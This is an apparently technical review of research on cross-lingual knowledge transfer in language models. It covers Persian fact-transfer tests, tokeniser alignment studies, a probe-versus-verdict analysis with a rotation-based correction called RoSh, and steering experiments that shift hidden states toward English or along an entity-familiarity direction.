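Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for internationally known subjects. In the hard test, 25.0% of the facts about Persian subjects transferred, against 41.5% for the others. The 25.0% is only 6 of about 24 facts, since the model answered the rest of the 114 Persian-related facts incorrectly in English. In the random test, facts about Persian subjects transferred more often, at 55.2% against 48.7%. An Iranian name makes an Iranian city a good guess when most of the other options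 are elsewhere.

Low transfer could also mean that the model did not recognise the names. Removing every sentence about Einstein also removes the Persian spelling of his name, so the model has to identify him from letters it has never seen in that combination. The neutral sentences restore the name without the facts. Adding them lowered hard accuracy by 4.4 points when the test used statements but raised it by 2.9 points when it used questions. Because neutral sentences do not link the Persian name to the English one, this comparison cannot show whether unrecognised names caused the low transfer. Teaching the model only that the two names match would be a better test.

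### From small models to large ones

One model with well-aligned languages and no shared skill is enough to show that alignment does not guarantee transfer. But artificial settings are much weaker evidence of how often alignment occurs without transfer in large models, because natural languages are related in more complicated ways. In Othello, every move has an exact translation and there is only one board to represent. Natural languages differ in which facts they mention, and they also contain loanwords, quotations and translated text that may connect them.

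Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, found a similar gap between alignment and transfer in natural languages. They trained 39 models, each with a billion parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese, or on English together with one of the others. Apart from the languages, only the tokeniser varied. Its vocabulary always had 64,000 tokens but covered 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokeniser that covered fewer languages could give each one more tokens of its own.

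These tokenisers brought translated sentences closer together in the early and middle layers. For English and German, the share of sentences closest to their own translation first reached 90% at the 10th layer instead of the 13th. But the tokenisers did not make adding English to the training data more useful. To measure this, Von Rad and colleagues compared how well a bilingual model and a model trained on the same amount of the second language alone predicted text in that language. Averaged over the four language pairs, no tokeniser changed the result by more than half a percentage point.

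The results for facts were different. The researchers switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other. They corrected for general damage to recall and expressed the result as a share of the damage from switching off the other language's own neurons. For Arabic, this share rose from 10% with the 419-language tokeniser to 33% with the two-language tokeniser, and for French it rose from 34% to 56%. The two results are compatible because predicting ordinary text depends on much besides facts, so more sharing of facts could easily go unnoticed in the overall score. But the test used facts that the model answered correctly in both languages, and it may have learned them from both, so shared neurons do not show that a fact learned in one language became available in the other.

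Von Rad and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, and their languages were already well aligned with each other in the later layers, whichever tokeniser was used. If those layers matter most for transfer, better alignment in the earlier layers would have done little to improve it.

Model size matters more for the amount of transfer than for its possible causes. Blum and colleagues saw little change when they made their models ten times smaller or larger, but even the larger ones had only about 20 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model in several probing studies. The benefit of parallel data may also depend on the setting. Parallel data helped a lot with invented facts, but *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), a study of four 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on English and Finnish, reports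 in its title that translated text was of limited use. These findings do not directly conflict, because teaching a model the same facts in both languages differs from giving it translated sentences.

The Persian models are public, so researchers could use them to test entity familiarity more directly. They could train a probe on English questions to tell real people from invented ones, then apply it to Persian questions about people who never appeared in the Persian training text. For comparison, they could ask the same questions of the model trained on the full Persian text. If the probe worked on both models, familiarity would carry over between languages even where most facts do not. If it worked only on the model trained on the full text, a high transfer ratio in an ordinary model could just reflect the same people appearing in its training text in both languages.

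## Realigning one language with another inside the model

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model fails to use in its answers. If this happens more often in Arabic than in English, a model may judge Arabic claims badly even though its hidden states contain the information needed. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in eight languages by comparing a model's true-or-false verdicts with those of probes on the same claims.

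### Verdicts and probes on the same claims

The test has 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. All of them fill 18 short templates from a data set by Qi and colleagues, although the paper presents them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopaedic facts. Twin cities, shared borders and official languages account for 73% of the claims. For example, "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" is true and "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria" is false.

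Each prompt asks in the claim's own language whether the claim is true, and tells the model to answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, Ahmad and colleagues compute how strongly its output layer prefers TRUE at the prompt point:

$$s = (w_{\text{TRUE}} - w_{\text{FALSE}}) \cdot h_L$$

where $h_L$ is the final hidden state and the two $w$ are the output layer's weights for the two words. This score works much like a linear probe, except that its weights come from the model's own training and are the same for every language. If the direction that separates true from false claims is turned in Arabic, the verdict suffers as an English-trained probe would.

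Across eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the verdict's average AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. For the smallest model, Llama-3B, it fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. But a linear probe on Arabic hidden states from the middle of the same model reached 0.871.

A score near 0.5 can also come from a software fault. DeepSeek-67B at first scored 0.501 in Chinese and 0.517 in Russian because its tokeniser was deleting all non-Latin text. With a working tokeniser it scored 0.855 and 0.876.

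Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate probe in each language on 750 labelled claims and tested it on the other 750. The 0.871 is therefore the score of a probe trained and tested in Arabic. It shows that the model's hidden states for Arabic text separate true from false claims, but an English-trained probe might still fail on them.

### Weaker encoding and weaker reading

Let $V$ be the AUROC of the verdict and $P$ that of the probe, in English or in another language $x$. The gap between the two verdicts then splits into two parts:

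$$V_{en} - V_x = \underbrace{(P_{en} - P_x)}_{\text{weaker encoding}} + \underbrace{\big[(P_x - V_x) - (P_{en} - V_{en})\big]}_{\text{weaker reading}}$$

The first part is the drop in what a probe can find. The second is how much further the verdict falls short of the probe in language $x$ than in English, where it already falls 0.066 short. On average, the gap of 0.046 consists of 0.026 from weaker encoding and 0.021 from weaker reading, with a small rounding difference. The paper's averages for each model give very different splits:

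| Model | Gap between verdicts | Weaker encoding | Weaker reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |

Weaker reading mostly affects the two smallest models and almost disappears in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. The DeepSeek row is unreliable because the paper gives an average verdict score of 0.861 outside English, while the model's scores for the seven languages average 0.830. The higher figure matches the average without Arabic, where DeepSeek scored only 0.642. With Arabic included, the gap is 0.045 and the last column is about −0.006.

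The label "weaker encoding" may also be too strong. A probe trained on 750 claims can miss information, and some of the translations are faulty. In the Polish claims, for example, nouns appear in their dictionary form where the grammar requires a different ending.

Conversely, a probe can score higher than the verdict by learning patterns in the data set, such as which countries appear more often in true claims. Ahmad and colleagues kept all translations of a claim on the same side of the train-test split, but they do not report keeping claims about the same entity together. Subtracting the English shortfall removes this advantage only if the patterns are equally easy to learn in every language.

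A small model given a question in Arabic may tend to answer in Arabic. The English answer words would then both be unlikely, and comparing their probabilities could be a poor measure of the model's judgement. Part of Llama-3B's failure might also come from difficulty answering in English rather than difficulty using the information it has. Scoring the Arabic words for "true" and "false" as well would help to separate the two.

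### How the correction finds a rotation

Ahmad and colleagues propose RoSh to improve probes that work less well in another language. It shifts and rotates that language's hidden states onto those of English. Finding the rotation requires the same claims in both languages, but no true-or-false labels.

In the paper's toy example, each hidden state has three numbers. The model's fixed read-out uses only the first, which separates true from false claims in English but not in Arabic.

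First, RoSh subtracts each language's average, which is (5, 5, 0) for Arabic and (0, 0, 0) for English, so the English states stay as they are:

| Claim | Arabic | Arabic minus its average | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First true claim | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Second true claim | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| First false claim | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| Second false claim | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

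The last two columns, with one claim per row, form the matrices $A$ and $B$. RoSh then looks for the matrix $R$ that brings $AR$ as close as possible to $B$ while keeping all distances and angles unchanged. This problem has an exact solution. RoSh multiplies the two matrices, splits the product into its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, and leaves out the stretching factors in $\Sigma$:

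$$A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 & 0 \\ 16 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Finally, it applies the result to each Arabic hidden state $h$ and adds the English average:

$$h' = (h - \mu_{ar})R + \mu_{en}$$

The true claim at (4, 7, 0) first moves to (−1, 2, 0) and then to (2, 1, 0), the same point as its English version. The other three claims also end up at the same points as their English versions, so the read-out works again.

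The four claims do not vary in the third dimension, so they cannot determine what $R$ should do there. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale, because 750 claims are too few to determine a rotation in 3,072 or more dimensions. This seems to matter little in practice. At least 98.3% of the variation in new claims lay within the dimensions that the fitting claims covered, and in two models, using a different rotation that fit equally well changed the AUROC by less than 0.001.

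A shift and a rotation can be undone, so they neither add nor remove information about whether a claim is true. If they improve the verdict, the information must already have been in the hidden state, in a form that the later layers could not use well.

RoSh changes only the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at up to three layers, and the remaining layers then process the corrected state. It chooses the layers one at a time, using truth labels to test which layer gives the best AUROC on part of the fitting data.

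### What the correction achieved

With the correction, the average verdict score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and the gap to English shrank by 75% on average, or about 68% if DeepSeek's Arabic score is included. Scores improved in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, close to its English score of 0.857. But Mistral-7B reached only 0.674 in Arabic and DeepSeek only 0.658, so the correction does not always fix a poor verdict score.

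Ahmad and colleagues also ran controls that each change one part of the method. These are average scores outside English:

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| Correct map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
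| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The control with mismatched claims is the most informative. It uses the same Arabic and English hidden states but pairs each Arabic claim with the wrong English one, and the verdict becomes much worse than with no correction. The gain therefore depends on matching individual claims, not just on making the two languages similar overall. The random rotation is less informative, since arbitrarily rotating the whole hidden state would probably disrupt any model. A shift alone helps here because the later layers are not linear, though it could not change the AUROC of a linear probe.

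Mistral-7B's verdict score in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, above its English score of 0.834. Aligning Portuguese with English shouldn't by itself produce a better verdict than English does. One possible reason is that the search for layers used Portuguese truth labels, while the English verdict received no tuning. Applying the inverse maps to English lowered its score from 0.870 to 0.842, so such changes do not automatically help, but a fair comparison would include a similar search for English.

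The correction helped with more than verdicts on the 18 templates. On KLAR, another set of factual questions, it raised the non-English accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models by 4.6 to 6.2 points.

None of these experiments tests how well a probe transfers between languages, but the 750 held-out claims would allow such a test. An English-trained probe could score their Arabic hidden states before and after the rotation at layer 14 of Llama-3B, the earliest layer that the Arabic correction changes. If the probe already worked before the rotation, the two languages would share a truth direction at that layer, and the verdict would have failed for another reason.

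### Why the unconstrained map hurt verdicts but helped probes

When the linear map did not have to preserve distances and angles, it lowered the average verdict from 0.820 to 0.786. Xiao and colleagues also used an unconstrained map, but theirs brought transferred probes almost up to own-language accuracy. The number of examples does not explain the difference, because Xiao and colleagues had about 480 pairs of questions and Ahmad and colleagues had 750 pairs of claims, both far fewer than the number of dimensions.

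The main difference is probably that a linear probe uses one direction of the mapped state and ignores errors in all others, while the later layers of a model combine many directions. Suppose a feature has the same spread in Arabic and English and a correlation of 0.5 between them. If nothing else helps to predict the feature, a least-squares map halves its Arabic value to minimize the average squared error. A probe that reads only this feature still ranks all items in the same order, but the later layers receive a state in which the feature has half its usual strength relative to others. A rotation cannot distort a state in this way. Ahmad and colleagues also point to rescaling, since the map discards less than 2% of a new hidden state. They applied the map at up to three layers in succession, so errors could also build up.

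The fitting data also had different roles. Xiao and colleagues fitted the map to the same questions that had trained the probe, so the map could carry label information from the probe's training into the new language. The model's output layer was never trained on the labels of the 750 claims, so the map had no such advantage there. The controls also used the layers the search had chosen for the rotation, and other layers might have suited the unconstrained map better.

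The position of the hidden state is a less likely cause, because both teams read the state before the model answers. Xiao and colleagues read it at the end of the question, and Ahmad and colleagues read it after the instruction and the claim, when the model is about to choose between TRUE and FALSE.

The two findings are compatible because an unconstrained map can preserve the information one linear probe uses while damaging the state for the rest of the model. Researchers could check this by applying an English-trained probe at the corrected layer and, for the same mapped states, recording the model's verdict at the end.

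### Steering towards English

Simpler methods change a hidden state by adding one vector. In an early example, *Language Representation Projection* (Xu, Li and Xiong, 2023) shifted the hidden states of a non-English question by the difference between the average hidden states for English and for the question's language, so that the middle layers received something closer to English. It reversed the shift at a later layer so that the model could answer in the original language. Average accuracy on non-English factual questions rose from 18.0% to 21.7% for BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, but only from 20.0% to 20.6% for mBERT, an older one. English accuracy was about 35% in both models, so most of the gap remained.

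RoSh does not need the second shift for its verdicts because the answer words are in English whatever language the question is in. This is another reason to check whether RoSh improves access to knowledge or makes it easier to answer in English.

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn asked whether models work in a space shared across languages. They gave six Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models multiple-choice questions and passed intermediate hidden states through the output layer. They compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. In the smaller models, the middle layers favoured English. Larger models increasingly favoured the question's language, for example from layer 22 onwards in Gemma 2 27B.

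Models tended to answer less accurately in languages where they relied less on English, and those languages shared fewer correct answers with other languages. Lim and colleagues report that the effect on transfer is weaker in larger models. This holds for one reading test, where the correlation went from −0.5 in the smallest Qwen model to 0 in the largest, but on a test of common sense it stayed at about −0.9. The correlations alone do not show that leaving the shared space causes errors, because languages with little training text may both lie further from English and be harder for the model.

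Probes don't necessarily transfer worse in larger models. A hidden state can be closer to Korean words than to English ones because of a constant offset, which would not change a probe's AUROC. Xiao and colleagues found similar transfer patterns in Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and in the verdict experiment the gap to English was largest in the two smallest models. Large models may be better at using each language's own form of the information.

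Lim and colleagues then intervened. For each language $m$, they averaged the difference between English and non-English hidden states over 50 parallel questions and added a multiple of it at the last token of new prompts:

$$h' = h + \gamma\, v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big(h_i^{en} - h_i^{m}\big)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ moves the average of the original questions exactly onto the English average, but Gemma 2 2B did best with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, which pushes the state well past it. Either steering does more than align the averages at that token, or it needs a larger push to make up for the earlier tokens, which stay unchanged. Negative values of $\gamma$ made the model less accurate and less consistent.

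Steering helped small models more than large ones. For Qwen2.5 32B, it could make answers on two of the three tests more consistent with English but less accurate. Matching the English answer is no improvement when the model knows more in the other language, as Kang and Kim found for some questions about Korea.

A study of steering should therefore measure consistency and correctness separately. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) measures consistency by collecting 20 free-form answers per fact in each language, converting them to English and comparing how often each answer occurs. It checks correctness separately. Before steering, all four models it tested gave answers that varied with the language. The same method could show whether RoSh also makes free-form answers more accurate.

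### Does a familiarity direction work in a second language?

Most of these interventions move one language towards another. Brzezinka instead moved Polish hidden states along a direction for entity familiarity, to see whether this changed Gemma-4-12B's answers. The direction is the average hidden state for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones, at layer 30.

Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised the model's refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered the rate from 73% to 0%, and the model then made up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals in Polish, only broken text at high strength.

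The direction can therefore control refusals, but the experiment does not show that the model normally uses it to decide whether to answer. Brzezinka added it at every token, including those in the answer, and tested it on the same athletes used to define it. The direction could also reflect other differences between the groups, such as how natural the names look.

Brzezinka ran the intervention only on Polish questions. Other researchers have moved directions for other properties between languages. In the Othello models of Hua and colleagues, a probe from one language could change the board in another almost as well as a probe from the same language. Rahbar found that adding one language's direction for grammatical agreement could help when a model was reading another language. Neither result shows that a familiarity direction would behave the same way.

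One could test this by adding the Polish direction while Gemma-4 answers English questions about new athletes, and comparing its effect with that of a direction derived from English questions and added at the same strength. Gemma-4 suits this test because its familiarity probes lost some accuracy on new names when the question changed language. If the Polish direction still controlled refusals in English, the later layers would be using something common to both languages that the probe had only partly captured. If only the English direction worked, the model would probably use the familiarity signal differently in each language.
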